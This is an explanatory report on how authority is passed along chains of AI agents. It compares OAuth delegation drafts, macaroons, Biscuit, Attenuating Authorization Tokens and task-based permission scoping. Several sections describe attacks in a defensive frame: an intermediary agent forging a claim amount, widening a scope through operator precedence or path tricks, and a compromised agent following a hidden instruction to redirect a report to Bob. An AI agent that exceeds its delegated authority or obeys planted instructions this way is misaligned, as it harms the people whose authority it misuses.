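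A2A does not require a request for authorization to carry a signed record of the original principal and every handover since. Lotfi and colleagues propose adding this record to the protocol or to a standard extension, because the protection fails if any agent in the chain can leave the record out. The resulting credential should also work only at a named service and only with the key of the agent that needs it, as with DPoP, the proof-of-possession standard for OAuth tokens. The researchers found a violation in a formal model without the signed record and none with it, as they did when testing their repair for skill claims. They reported the weakness to A2A's maintainers and are working with its steering committee on a repair.

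They suggest token exchange as one way to build the record. Token exchange would restore the names that A2A drops, but not the missing evidence of agreement or limits.

### Adding signatures to the chain

Several drafts from 2026 try to supply that evidence. *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds a list of records alongside the nested names, one for each handover between agents. Each record must contain the agent that gave the authority, the agent that received it, the time, and the authorization server's signature. It can also contain the scope, a more detailed policy, a readable summary of the job, and a reference to the person's original consent. The agent that gave the authority should also sign, so that a compromised server can't invent a handover and the agent can't later deny making one.

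With these records, the store could confirm that the reviewing agent was permitted to read only the text, and reject a later token for the tables. But the scope and the policy are both optional. In the minimal version, the limits appear only in each token's own scope, and the store normally receives only the last token. Liu and colleagues require the store to verify that no scope grew along the chain, which it can't do if the token omits the earlier scopes. It would have to check with the authorization server or trust it, as before. A firm that wants evidence of the limits should therefore require the optional scope.

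The draft also lets the employee intervene. When the firm's agent first asks to delegate to the reviewing agent, the authorization server can ask for the employee's approval and supply a page showing which agent would receive the authority, what it could do, and whether the handover leaves the firm's systems. Once the employee approves, the firm's agent repeats its request. Liu and colleagues recommend this step for new agents, high-risk operations and most handovers between organisations, though an earlier standing permission can replace it. Without standing permissions, long chains would soon flood users with requests, which South expects them to approve by reflex.

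The suggested default maximum is five handovers. Each handover adds a record of roughly 500 to 1,000 bytes, so five could take up as much as 5 kilobytes, and many web proxies accept only 8 kilobytes of headers in total. A token can instead carry a reference to a chain stored at the authorization server, but fetching the chain takes another request.

Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, concentrate on proving the path. They define six variants, made by combining two kinds of evidence with three levels of disclosure. In the "declared" variants, recipients rely on the authorization server's word. In the "verified" ones, each agent signs a proof when it acts toward the next service. The proof covers the workflow, the state of the chain so far, the agents it can see in the chain, and the intended target. The server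 then combines each proof with the previous state, roughly as follows:

*cₙ = H(w, cₙ₋₁, H(pₙ))*

Here *pₙ* is the signed proof for step *n*, *cₙ₋₁* is the result of the previous step, and *w* stands for details such as the workflow's identifier. *H* is a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. The server signs each result. If someone alters the reviewing agent's proof afterwards, its fingerprint changes and the later results no longer match. A dishonest server could recalculate the results, but it could not forge the reviewing agent's signature.

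An agent joins this chain only when it acts toward another service, not when it receives a token, so the chain doesn't show whether the receiving agent accepted the work. Prasad and colleagues offer an optional signed acknowledgment to record that acceptance. An agent may send one only after it has finished the job or saved enough information to recover it. If the reviewing company later billed the firm, both could use the acknowledgment to prove which request the company had accepted, but not that the review was any good.

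How much of the chain to disclose is a separate choice, because a full chain can reveal too much. A company considering an acquisition may not want each internal reviewer to know who else is involved, while the chief executive may need to see more of the chain before approving the deal. The server can show each recipient the whole chain, a selected part, or only the current actor. Access decisions can use whatever it shows, unlike the nested names in ordinary token exchange. But under partial disclosure, an agent signs only the part of the chain it can see, so its signature doesn't protect against a server that falsifies the rest.

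| | Token exchange | Delegation chain | Verified actor chain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source | Jones and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Prasad and colleagues |
| Earlier agents | Names, for information only | A record for each handover | All, some or none, as the server's policy allows |
| Evidence that the giving agent agreed | None | Its signature, recommended | Its signature, required |
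| Evidence that the receiving agent accepted | None | None | Its signature, optional |
| Limits at each step | Only the latest scope | Scope and policy, both optional | The intended target, but no general policy |

The delegation chain seems the better fit for the report task if the firm makes the optional fields compulsory, because the limits matter more here than a perfect history. The verified actor chain provides stronger evidence of who took part. There is no obvious reason a system couldn't combine the two.

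Both have trouble at the boundary between companies. In one method that Liu and colleagues describe, the receiving company's authorization server signs the older records again. Anyone further along can then check them with a single key, but has to trust that company's account of what the earlier server signed, unless the agents' own signatures are present. In the actor-chain draft, the receiving server may replace the employee's identifier with a local alias. Prasad and colleagues say their cryptographic chain doesn't prove that the old and new identifiers mean the same person. The path between agents may therefore be provable, but its connection to the employee depends on records that the two companies' servers have to keep.

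Neither draft is yet a settled standard to build on. Both expire in December 2026 unless renewed, the one by Liu and colleagues on the 8th and the one by Prasad and colleagues on the 17th. There are also competing designs. *OAuth Actor Receipts for Delegation Provenance* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes signed receipts for earlier handovers, and a companion draft posted with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has agents sign to confirm their own participation. *OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent sign the next agent's token itself, without contacting the authorization server for each handover.

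### A test on a medical claim

In *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026) built a delegation chain on top of A2A and attacked it. They used an invented medical reimbursement case. A client program starts the request and passes it to the patient's agent, which writes an authorization specifying a maximum amount, a beneficiary, the treatment, the insurance coverage and the permitted action. The hospital's agent validates the claim and forwards it to the insurer's agent, which decides on it.

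The team ran this workflow in four configurations, each adding a layer to the one before. The times in the table are medians for the local security processing.

| Configuration | What it adds | Time | Data sent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C0 | Nothing beyond the A2A workflow | 0.02 ms | 513 bytes |
| C1 | A signed description of the immediate caller | 1.09 ms | 996 bytes |
| C2 | Evidence of the authorization, carried along the whole chain | 3.00 ms | 2,893 bytes |
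| C3 | A new signature on every request | 5.11 ms | 3,870 bytes |

C2 and C3 serve different purposes. The signature on a request proves that the hospital's agent sent it, but not that the patient's agent approved the claim. The authorization evidence is meant to establish that approval, but can't show who is presenting it. For the same reason, the insurer's agent keeps separate lists of used requests and used authorizations. Otherwise, the hospital's agent could put an old authorization in a new, correctly signed request and get the same claim paid again.

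The system rejected 14 of 15 adversarial conditions. These included a false sender, altered text, an unauthorized participant, expired evidence, replays, and changes to each of the five fields in the authorization. In the remaining condition, the researchers took the permissions that the patient's agent had passed to the hospital's agent and added permission to approve the reimbursement. The check accepted the longer list because it covered only the names, their order and the final destination, and did not compare the permissions at one handover with those at the next. The researchers tested this check in isolation. In the complete system, an outsider would need the key that protects the evidence to exploit the gap.

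The results show convincingly that the layers work as intended, but they are not enough to estimate how often real attacks would fail. The team repeated five of the attacks 100 times each and the system rejected all 500, but the repetition adds little evidence because a wrong signature fails every time. The four participants were also known in advance, and the tests did not cover key distribution, revocation or several copies of the insurer's agent checking requests at once.

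The added delay looks small. 95% of runs took less than about 13 milliseconds, while agent tasks in the tests of SAGA, the contact registry, took at least 28 seconds. The millisecond timings exclude network delays, though, and a real deployment might have to contact other companies' servers for keys or the status of a token.

Donno and colleagues also compared their system with six earlier designs and found that none combined delegation over several handovers with a full evaluation on A2A. One of the six, from *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025), models how a person can delegate to an agent in a way that others can authenticate, authorize and audit. Donno and colleagues judge that it establishes where the authority came from but only partly covers chains of agents, and that it relies on policy to keep permissions from growing. It is therefore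 more useful for the employee's instruction to the firm's agent than for the two handovers that follow.

### How a limit of EUR 120 became EUR 9,000

An attack that changed the maximum amount failed in the main test. It succeeded in a separate experiment, in which Donno and colleagues gave the hospital's agent the key that protects the authorization evidence. The patient's agent had authorized up to EUR 120. The hospital's agent raised this to EUR 9,000, recalculated the protected evidence to match, added its own genuine entry to the chain, and signed the request with its own key. The insurer's agent accepted the request even though every check worked as designed.

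The evidence relied on an HMAC, a code calculated from a message and a secret key. The recipient repeats the calculation with the same key and compares the results. This detects changes made by anyone without the key, but anyone who can check a code can also create one. The insurer's agent therefore knew that somebody with the shared key had approved EUR 9,000, but could not tell whether it was the patient's agent or the hospital's.

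A digital signature lets agents check an authorization without being able to create one. The patient's agent would sign the authorization with a private key that it never shares, and the others would check it with the matching public key. The hospital's agent could still write EUR 9,000 into the message, but the signature for EUR 120 would no longer match, and the hospital's agent couldn't make a new one. This works only if the insurer's agent insists on the signature of the patient's agent in particular and gets the public key from a source that the hospital doesn't control. Donno and colleagues recommend keeping the originator's signature throughout the chain as one of several possible repairs, but they did not test it.

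Such a signature would also stop an honest intermediary from editing the authorization, even to lower the amount. The hospital's agent would have to leave the original intact and attach its own, stricter limit. The signature would prove only what the patient's agent signed. If the patient had agreed to EUR 120 and the agent misread the instruction as EUR 9,000, the insurer would receive a valid authorization for the wrong amount.

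### Representation, mandate and delegation in law

Every token so far starts with a person, and the system assumes that this person has the right to give the instruction. The employee may have no right to show the firm's draft to outside companies, and nobody could detect this from the signatures further down the chain. In November 2026, Marie Eichholtzer, a digital specialist at the World Bank, set out three legal concepts that help here (reported in Biometric Update, *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do*). Representation is the basis on which one party may act for another. A mandate is a defined grant of authority. Delegation means passing that authority on, where the grant permits it.

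In the report task, the employee's job might be the basis for representing the firm, and the instruction to prepare and send this report would be the mandate. The handover to the reviewing agent is delegation. In OAuth, "delegation" has a looser meaning that covers any case where one party visibly acts for another. A token can therefore show delegation in this technical sense even when the person had no legal right to delegate.

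Eichholtzer also rated how well existing public identity systems can answer the questions that a government service should ask before it lets an agent act:

| What the service needs to know | Rating |
| --- | --- |
| Who is the person approving this? | Strong |
| On whose behalf is the agent acting? | Partial |
| May this person represent this company? | Weak |
| Does this action fall within the agent's authority? | To be built |

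These are one specialist's broad judgments, and countries surely differ. But the order fits the technical evidence that names have been easier to pass along a chain than limits on authority. The employee's authority depends on whether somebody may represent the company, and proof of that often rests on administrative records alone.

Eichholtzer wants each grant to record who the principal is, who granted the authority, who will act, what the actor may do and within what limits, whether the actor may act alone, whether the grant is still valid, and whether the actor may delegate further. The example token has a principal, an actor, a scope and an expiry time, but it doesn't record whether a second person must agree. The "may_act" entry can name a permitted next actor, which only partly covers further delegation.

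A service can keep such grants itself, look them up elsewhere, or accept a signed document that the agent presents. Finland's Suomi.fi e-Authorizations is a public lookup service that lets online services check in real time whether someone may act for another person or organisation. The European Union is testing signed documents, which a service can verify even offline. A lookup will usually be more current, but a signed document seems better suited to a chain that crosses borders, where the service may not have access to the register.

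The World Bank is working on common rules with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for communications technology. In July 2026 the ITU launched a focus group on trust and identity for people and AI agents, with the backing of 54 governments. The group can't issue binding standards, but it passes its proposals to bodies that can. The World Bank advises governments not to wait for the results. They can already decide who grants and withdraws authority, and test a single type of transaction from the first grant of authority to its withdrawal.

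## How can permissions be made to shrink at every handover?

With ordinary token exchange, the document store has to trust the authorization server to compare the old scope with the new one at each handover. Several newer token designs let the store make this comparison itself. They build on attenuation, which means that an agent can pass on no more authority than it has.

### The subset rule

Let *C(T)* be the set of requests that token *T* permits, where a request consists of an operation, its arguments and the time. When an agent with token *Tᵢ₋₁* creates token *Tᵢ* for the next agent, the rule is:

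*C(Tᵢ) ⊆ C(Tᵢ₋₁)*

The symbol ⊆ means "is a subset of" and allows the two sets to be equal. Permissions can therefore shrink or stay the same at a handover, but they can't grow.

It follows by induction that no later token permits anything beyond what the first token, *T₀*, permits. *C(T₀)* is a subset of itself. If *C(Tᵢ₋₁)* is a subset of *C(T₀)*, then so is *C(Tᵢ)*, because every request in *C(Tᵢ)* is also in *C(Tᵢ₋₁)* and therefore in *C(T₀)*. This holds for a chain of any length. If one agent creates tokens for a hundred others, it applies to each branch separately, but not to what the branches do in total.

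The rule applies to arguments and times as well as operations, because a request includes all three. Permission to read pages 12 to 18 is narrower than permission to read pages 1 to 40, and a token that expires at 14:30 is narrower than one that expires at 15:00. The number of handovers needs a separate limit, because it concerns who may create tokens rather than what they permit. Each token can carry its depth in the chain, which rises by one at each handover, and a maximum depth, which later agents may lower but not raise.

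The store has to check every handover. Suppose the firm's agent may read both the draft and the source records, but gives the reviewing agent access only to the draft. If the reviewing agent then creates a token for the records, that token is still within the authority of the firm's agent, so a store that compared only the first and last tokens would accept it. *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (Hassan, 2026) requires the verifier to check each link and reject the whole chain if one fails. Donno and colleagues' medical-claim system made no such comparison, so its check let through an added permission to approve the reimbursement.

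### Macaroons

Macaroons were an early way to let the holder of a web token narrow its permissions without help. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) starts from cookies, the strings that a website gives a browser and gets back with each request. According to the authors' slides, cookies are popular because they are simple, but they are easy to steal and carry broad authority. A macaroon is a similar token to which any holder can add restrictions, called "caveats".

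The construction uses HMAC, the keyed code that also protected the reimbursement limit in Donno and colleagues' system. The issuing service has a secret root key *K* and chooses an identifier for the macaroon. The first signature is:

*s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)*

To add a restriction *cᵢ*, the holder uses the current signature as the key for the next one:

*sᵢ = HMAC(sᵢ₋₁, cᵢ)*

The macaroon contains the identifier, the restrictions and only the latest signature. Suppose the firm's document store issues one to the firm's agent with signature *s₀*. The firm's agent adds *c₁*, "read the draft only", replaces *s₀* with *s₁*, and sends the result to the reviewing agent. The reviewing agent adds *c₂*, "tables only", replaces *s₁* with *s₂*, and sends the result to the checking agent. Neither agent needs *K* or has to contact the store to add its restriction.

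The checking agent can add a third restriction in the same way, but it can't remove *c₂*. A macaroon with only *c₁* needs the signature *s₁*, which the checking agent never received. To calculate *s₁* from *s₂*, it would have to recover an HMAC key from the output, and no practical method for that is known. It would also need *s₁* to calculate a matching signature if it changed *c₂* to "text and tables". The reviewing agent can keep its own copy with *s₁*, so delegating doesn't reduce its authority.

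Adding a restriction to a macaroon can never widen what it permits. The store grants a request only if it satisfies every restriction, so after *c* is added, the macaroon permits only the requests that it already permitted and that also satisfy *c*. The store therefore never has to work out which of two scopes is narrower, which is a hard problem for other designs.

To verify a macaroon, the store starts with *K* and the identifier, recalculates each signature in turn, and compares the last one with the signature in the macaroon. Every verifier therefore needs *K*, and anyone with *K* can also create a new macaroon with no restrictions.

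This hardly matters for the firm's own document store, because the same service issues and checks the macaroons. But if the firm wanted a hosted analysis service to accept the same macaroons, it would have to give that service *K*, and the service could then forge macaroons for the document store. A shared key of this kind let the hospital's agent change EUR 120 to EUR 9,000.

### Biscuit

Biscuit is an open-source token format that keeps the growing list of restrictions but replaces the shared key with public-key signatures. The Eclipse Foundation, which hosts the project, lists a reference implementation in Rust and versions for Java, Haskell, Python and JavaScript.

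A Biscuit token is a list of blocks. Each block signs the public key for the next one, and the last private key travels with the token, as a design note in RustRepo's copy of the project's documentation explains. It works roughly like this:

1. The issuer creates a new key pair. With its root private key, it signs the first block and the new public key together. It sends the token along with the new private key.
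2. To add a restriction, the holder creates another key pair. It signs the new block and the new public key with the private key that came with the token, then replaces that private key with the new one.
3. The verifier checks the first signature with the issuer's root public key. This confirms the key for the second signature, which confirms the key for the third, and so on.

If the checking agent receives a token with two blocks, it can't drop the second, because presenting the first block alone would require the private key that the reviewing agent discarded in step 2. A holder can also seal the token by signing all of it with the last private key and then deleting that key. Nobody can add more restrictions after that.

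The hosted analysis service now needs only the root public key, which lets it check tokens but not create them. Biscuit doesn't make theft any harder, though. Whoever has the token also has the key inside it, and Niyikiza notes that Biscuits are commonly used as bearer tokens. The service also has to run a logic engine, because Biscuit's restrictions are small programs in a variant of Datalog, a language for logical rules.

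### Attenuating Authorization Tokens

Niyikiza's proposal for Attenuating Authorization Tokens (AATs) ties each token to its holder. The March 2026 version has expired, but Niyikiza published a revision in June that expires on 17 December. An AAT lists the tools an agent may call and the values it may use for each argument. The firm's authorization server signs the first token, and the agents create later tokens themselves.

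Every AAT names its holder's public key. To delegate, the holder writes a new token that names the next agent's public key, and signs it with its own private key. When the last agent in the chain calls a tool, it signs a proof that covers the tool's name and all the arguments. Unlike a default DPoP proof, this proof would fail if someone changed an argument on the way, such as the recipient from Alice to Bob.

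Each new token also includes a fingerprint of its parent, which is useful when an agent has several tokens under the same key. Suppose the reviewing agent is working on two of the firm's reports and creates a token for the checking agent to use on the first. Without the fingerprint, the checking agent could present that token as part of the second job. It would gain no new permissions, but the store would log the access under the wrong report, and cancelling the first job might not stop the access.

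If a token restricts any argument of a tool, the enforcement point must reject a call that contains an argument the token doesn't name. For example, if a token allows only Alice in "to" and anything in "body", the enforcement point must reject a call that adds "cc", even though the token doesn't explicitly forbid it.

The March version had separate tokens for delegating and for calling tools. A planning agent with a delegation token could create tokens for others but could not call a tool with it, and switching between the types required a different key. Niyikiza dropped this distinction in June. An AAT now permits tool calls when it is the last in a verified chain, and separate keys for planning agents and tool-calling agents are only recommended. The change seems to have removed little protection, because under the March rules the holder of a delegation token could create a second key for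 itself and issue a tool-calling token to that key. The two types would not have stopped a compromised planner, though they made it easier to trace which component had acted.

AATs also don't name the person whose authority they carry. Niyikiza omitted that field deliberately, because nothing in the design would stop an agent from filling in a false name. The chain proves which keys passed authority to one another and within what limits, but somebody else has to connect those keys to companies and to the employee. Token exchange has roughly the opposite problem, since it passes along the names but not the earlier limits.

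### The report task over three handovers

In the report task, the authorization server could issue the first AAT to the firm's agent. The firm's agent creates the second for the reviewing agent, which creates the third for the checking agent. Their scopes might look like this:

| | Firm's agent | Reviewing agent | Checking agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read source records | The 40 approved records | Not permitted | Not permitted |
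| Read draft: part | Text or tables | Text or tables | Tables |
| Read draft: page | 1 to 40 | 1 to 40 | 12 to 18 |
| Send report | To Alice | Not permitted | Not permitted |
| Expires | 17:00 | 15:00 | 14:30 |
| Depth and maximum | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

At 14:10 the checking agent asks for the table on page 14. It sends the store all three tokens and a signed proof. In simplified form, the store then does the following:

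1. It checks the first token's signature with the authorization server's public key.
2. It checks that the key named in each token signed the next one, and that each fingerprint matches the parent.
3. It checks that no token outlives its parent, and that the depth rises by one each time and stays within the maximum.
4. It compares the tools and arguments of each token with those of its parent. "Tables" is one of the values "text or tables", and pages 12 to 18 lie within pages 1 to 40.
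5. It checks the request against the last token, which permits the table on page 14.
6. It checks that the proof matches the request, that the checking agent's key signed it, and that it is recent.

The store can do all of this offline, since it needs only the tokens, the proof and the authorization server's public key.

Suppose the checking agent finds a total that looks wrong and asks to see the source records. The reviewing agent issues a new token that permits reading both the tables and the records. It signs the token correctly, and the chain passes the first three steps. In step 4, the store rejects the chain because the checking agent's token contains "read source records" and the reviewing agent's does not. The new token doesn't work even for the table on page 14, because a single violation makes the whole chain invalid.

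The reviewing agent can't get around this either. If it adds the records to its own token, the signature of the firm's agent no longer matches. If it leaves out its own token and attaches the new one directly to the first, step 2 fails because the firm's agent didn't sign the new one. The checking agent can't extend the chain because the chain is already at its maximum depth.

The checking agent also receives a copy of the first token, which permits much more than its own. It can't use that token without the private key of the firm's agent. In a June 2026 exchange on the OAuth mailing list, Neil Madden pointed out that macaroons are stronger in this respect, because a recipient never gets the earlier signatures, and Niyikiza agreed that AATs lack this property. With AATs, a thief who has the chain and steals the key of the firm's agent can use that agent's token until it expires. The earlier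 tokens stay valid on purpose, because an agent that delegates parts of a job usually has to keep working itself.

Madden also asked why Niyikiza didn't use macaroons. Niyikiza replied that they work well when the verifier has the secret or can rely on a service that does, but AATs are meant for chains that cross organisations. In the report task, a macaroon would be enough for the document store, and AATs become more attractive once outside services have to check the same chain.

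With the recommended tolerance of 30 seconds either way, a copied proof remains usable for about a minute. Repeating a request to read a table is harmless, but a mail service has to remember which proofs it has accepted, or it could send the same report twice. An AAT is usually 1 to 4 kilobytes, so a chain often exceeds the header limits of common web proxies and should go in the request body.

The comparison in step 4 is the newest and least proven part of the design. Niyikiza says the other checks rely on well-established techniques, whereas formal verification of this one is still in progress. So far, a model checker has found no counterexample with up to eight constraints and eight values. This makes a simple mistake in the rules less likely, but it doesn't prove that the rules work for larger tokens or that each company's software follows them.

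### AIP's measurements

*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) builds and measures a similar system, the Agent Identity Protocol. It uses a short signed token for a single handover and a Biscuit token for longer chains. The first block of a chain sets the permitted tools, a budget, an expiry time and a maximum depth. Each handover adds a block that narrows these limits and must give a reason for the delegation. The last agent can add a final block with its result and the cost.

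| What Prakash measured | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Verifying a short token | 0.049 ms in Rust, 0.189 ms in Python |
| Verifying a chain of depth 5 | 0.745 ms in Rust, 0.447 ms in Python |
| Size of a short token | 356 bytes |
| Growth of a chain | 340 to 380 bytes per block |
| Added time for a tool call over local HTTP | 0.18 to 0.22 ms |
| Added time for a task with two language-model calls | 2.35 ms out of 2,749 ms |

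These figures show that checking signatures takes almost no time compared with running a language model. They come from one laptop processor, an Apple M3 Max, with no real network between the agents. The test with the language model had only ten runs. The conclusion would probably hold on slower hardware, since the model took about a thousand times longer than the protocol. Real deployments would also have to fetch other agents' keys, which could easily take longer than checking the signatures.

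Prakash tested AIP against six kinds of attack, 100 times each: calling a tool outside the agent's scope, delegating too many times, using an expired token, presenting a token signed with the wrong key, altering a token, and giving no reason for a delegation. AIP rejected all 600 attempts. An ordinary signed token stopped four of the six kinds but not the excess delegation or the missing reason. In a separate test, AIP also rejected all 100 attempts to widen a token by adding tools, raising the budget or extending the expiry.

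As in Donno and colleagues' tests, repeating an attack adds little evidence, so the results are closer to six successful tests than to 600. The comparison with ordinary tokens also favors AIP, because ordinary tokens have no rules about depth or reasons for an attacker to break. AIP's rule about reasons is easy to satisfy, since any non-empty text passes.

The tests didn't cover the harder attacks. Prakash says that AIP doesn't prevent misuse of permitted tools or collusion between agents. It also doesn't stop somebody from replaying a captured token before it expires, and relies mainly on the security of the connection to prevent this. Tokens should last less than an hour, but that is still much longer than a copied AAT proof works, which is about a minute. The budget in an AIP token limits spending under that token, but the token doesn't record how much the agents have already spent.

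AIP also assumes that services carry out the checks. Prakash cites a 2025 security scan by Knostic of about 2,000 MCP servers, which found no authentication on any of them. MCP's authorization rules have improved since then, but even a well-made token gives no protection if the server doesn't check it.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, February 2026) made a related proposal, Delegation Capability Tokens, with which an agent would give the next one a restricted share of its authority. Prakash describes the tokens as based on macaroons and says the proposal has no protocol or implementation, so there are no results to compare with AIP's. If the tokens kept macaroons' HMAC construction, they would also keep the shared root key, which is awkward for agents from different companies.

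Birgisson and colleagues designed macaroons to carry arbitrary restrictions, so Prakash's further criticism, that they allow only simple conditions, seems mistaken. In practice, the restrictions are limited to those that the service checking the macaroon can interpret.

### Narrowing by the holder or by a server

The online alternative is to request a new token from an authorization server at every handover. OAuth token exchange works this way, and so does *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), a July draft that puts a dedicated Delegation Server in each trust domain. *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026) calls the offline and online approaches "halves of one design". The server already has the earlier scopes because it issued them, whereas an offline verifier has to reconstruct them from the tokens.

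| | The holder narrows the token | The server issues each token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delay at a handover | A local signature | A network round trip |
| Server unavailable | Agents can delegate until their tokens expire | Delegation stops |
| Central record | Only the first token, unless agents or services report the rest | Every handover |
| Control over who receives authority | The agent that delegates | The server, which can refuse |

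Speed is a fairly weak argument for holder-side narrowing. In Prakash's test, the two language-model calls took about 2.7 seconds, so even a 100-millisecond round trip would have added less than 4%. SAGA, the contact registry, also added very little time to its tasks. Delay matters more when an agent hands over hundreds of small jobs in a row. Prakash hasn't yet compared AIP with a working OAuth server, so these tests don't show how much time AIP would save.

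Availability is a better argument, because if every handover needs the firm's server, an outage there also stops work at the reviewing company. The reviewing company may also not want to report each of its internal handovers to a customer. With AATs, it can split the review between ten of its own agents without registering any of them with the firm.

In exchange, the firm gives up some control. An AAT's holder can name any public key as the next recipient, and the firm's server receives no record of it. The server can set a maximum depth, but this limits the number of handovers regardless of which companies are involved, so it can't enforce a rule such as "you may use your own agents but not anyone else's". Niyikiza also warns that setting the maximum too low encourages agents to share broad tokens because they can't create narrower ones.

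A server can't fully control where data goes either. If it refuses to give the checking agent a token, that agent can't make its own requests to the store. But the reviewing agent can still open the tables and send them to the checking agent in a message, so the data can still leave the reviewing company.

The two methods combine fairly well. The firm could require a request to its server, and perhaps the employee's approval, whenever authority passes to a new company. Within the reviewing company, agents could narrow their tokens themselves. To enforce the boundary, the store could require the last agent in the chain to present both the tokens and a certificate from the reviewing company's trust domain. The slower check would then happen at the handovers where the firm has the most reason to care who receives authority.

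### When software has to decide what "narrower" means

In designs where each token restates its whole scope, the store has to determine whether one scope lies within another. There are usually too many possible requests to try them all, so it needs rules that work on the text of the scopes. Lists and ranges are easy, but even simple scopes can mislead a careless program:

- If a token allows sending mail to anyone except Bob and Carol, then "anyone except Bob" has a shorter list but permits more.
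- If a token limits a query to 5,000 rows, a child token without that limit contains less text but permits any number of rows. Asor therefore treats a missing limit as a violation.
- If a token permits "drafts.*", it should cover "drafts.tables" but not "drafts-archive.tables", even though both begin with "drafts".

Scopes that contain small expressions are harder still. The March version of AATs allowed conditions in the Common Expression Language, in which "&&" means "and" and "||" means "or". Suppose a token requires `to == "alice"`, and an agent passes on this condition:

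```text
to == "alice" && urgent || to == "bob"
```

The new condition accepts urgent mail to Alice or any mail to Bob, because "and" takes precedence over "or". It is wider than the original condition, even though it starts with that condition and adds to it. The March rules prevented this by requiring the child to copy the parent's condition inside parentheses and to join each further condition, also in parentheses, with "and". In June, Niyikiza removed such expressions from the core design, along with text patterns and general negation. Anyone who adds a richer type of condition must supply a comparison procedure that always finishes, never accepts a wider scope, and returns the same result in every implementation.

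The procedure is allowed to reject a scope that really is narrower, and the current rules sometimes do. A token for "page 12 or page 14" is narrower than one for pages 1 to 40, but the rules don't cover a list under a range, so the store must reject it. The reviewing agent would then have to create two single-page tokens or one that also covers page 13. Wrongly rejecting a narrower scope is safer than wrongly accepting a broader one, but agents that are often rejected this way may start asking for broader scopes than they need.

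Macaroons and Biscuits avoid the comparison because holders only add conditions. The condition about Bob would do no harm there, since the original requirement that the recipient be Alice would still apply separately. But the service has to evaluate every added condition.

Both sides also have to read a scope in the same way. The drafts by Asor and Niyikiza both have a field named "del_max_depth", but they define it differently. In Niyikiza's design, a value of 2 allows a first token and two more, as in the report task. Under Asor's verification rule, it allows a first token and only one more. If the firm's server followed Asor's rule and the store followed Niyikiza's, the store would accept one more handover than the firm intended, and every signature would still be valid. Asor hopes the two drafts will converge.

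Arguments have the same problem. One of Asor's constraint types requires only that a value start with certain text. The path "/drafts/../records/payroll" starts with "/drafts/", but many file systems treat ".." as "go up one folder", so the path leads to the payroll records. The program that checks the path must interpret it the same way the file system will. Units can also be misread. AIP expresses budgets in whole cents, but its short tokens store them in a field named "budget_usd". A program that took a value of 50 to mean dollars would allow spending of 100 times the intended amount.

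### A smaller share of too much

The subset rule limits each agent to what the first token permits, so it can't correct a first token that permits too much. If the firm's agent starts with access to 10,000 records for a report that needs 40, it can pass on access to half of them and still give the next agent thousands that the report doesn't need. The rule also lets it pass on access to all 10,000, because the new scope may equal the old one.

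Niyikiza warns that a compromised agent in the middle of a chain can also narrow permissions in a way that serves an attacker. Suppose the first token allows the report to go to either Alice or Bob, because an earlier job involved both. An agent that has followed a hidden instruction could pass on permission to send it only to Bob. That permission is narrower than the agent's own, so the mail service would accept the chain and send the report to the wrong person. To prevent this, the firm would have had to leave Bob out of the first token.

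## How can authority be limited to the task in hand?

Leaving Bob out of the first token would have followed the principle of least privilege. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) states that every program and user should work with only the privileges the job requires. Mistakes and attacks still happen under this rule, but they do less damage.

Organisations settled for a looser version of least privilege. In role-based access control, which Ferraiolo and Kuhn of NIST described in 1992, an administrator attaches permissions to a job role, such as accountant, and then assigns people to roles. When the accountants need a new system, the administrator changes one role instead of hundreds of accounts. An archived NIST page, *Role Based Access Control (RBAC)*, credits the model's success to this lower cost of administration. *An Introduction to Role-Based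 Access Control* presents roles as a way to achieve least privilege, which is fair if "the job" means a person's whole occupation. But a role has to cover everything an accountant might do in a year, and most tasks need only a few of its permissions.

Companies often treat agents the same way. Microsoft (2026) advises companies to give each agent a managed identity and role-based permissions. If the firm did this, its reporting agent could access every record that any report might need.

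### Tasks that arrive as text

Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, argues that agents remove the reason for this compromise. Changing an employee's permissions for every task would take somebody's time, but an agent's task arrives as text that software can read, so a program can work out the necessary permissions in milliseconds when somebody assigns the task.

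The design comes from Noyan's earlier *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*. An agent gets a permission only if three layers allow it:

1. A role ceiling lists everything the department may ever do.
2. A classifier reads the task description and estimates how likely the task is to need each of 15 permissions. Riskier permissions require a higher estimate.
3. A few fixed rules remove one permission from a dangerous pair. For example, an agent that can read the database loses the ability to make web requests, unless company policy gives its department a reason to do both.

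Noyan evaluated the design with 600 invented tasks from six departments of a fictional company, 500 to train the classifier and 100 to test it. The classifier was RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters, tiny by current standards. Training took about 14 minutes on one graphics processor.

Noyan measured exposure by giving each of the 15 permissions a weight of 1 to 3 according to its risk, for a total of 31. The results show how much of that total each arrangement removed on average.

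| Layers in use | Exposure removed | Tasks missing a needed permission |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Role ceiling | 27.9% | 2% |
| Classifier | 84.2% | 21% |
| Role ceiling and classifier | 84.4% | 23% |
| All three | 84.4% | 23% |

The middle column can mislead because it counts every permission removed, including those the task needed. A system that granted nothing would score 100%. But the gap between roles and tasks is too large to come from the metric alone. The classifier removed 78.3% of the exposure that remained under the role ceiling, and only a small part of what it granted was unnecessary.

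The failures are a bigger problem. Before the experiments, Noyan set a standard for practical use: fewer than 10% of tasks should lack a permission they need, and average precision (the share of granted permissions that the tasks needed) should be at least 0.90. No setting met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model with six examples in its prompt, left only 11% of tasks without a permission they needed, but at the same thresholds it granted nearly twice as much unnecessary permission by weight.

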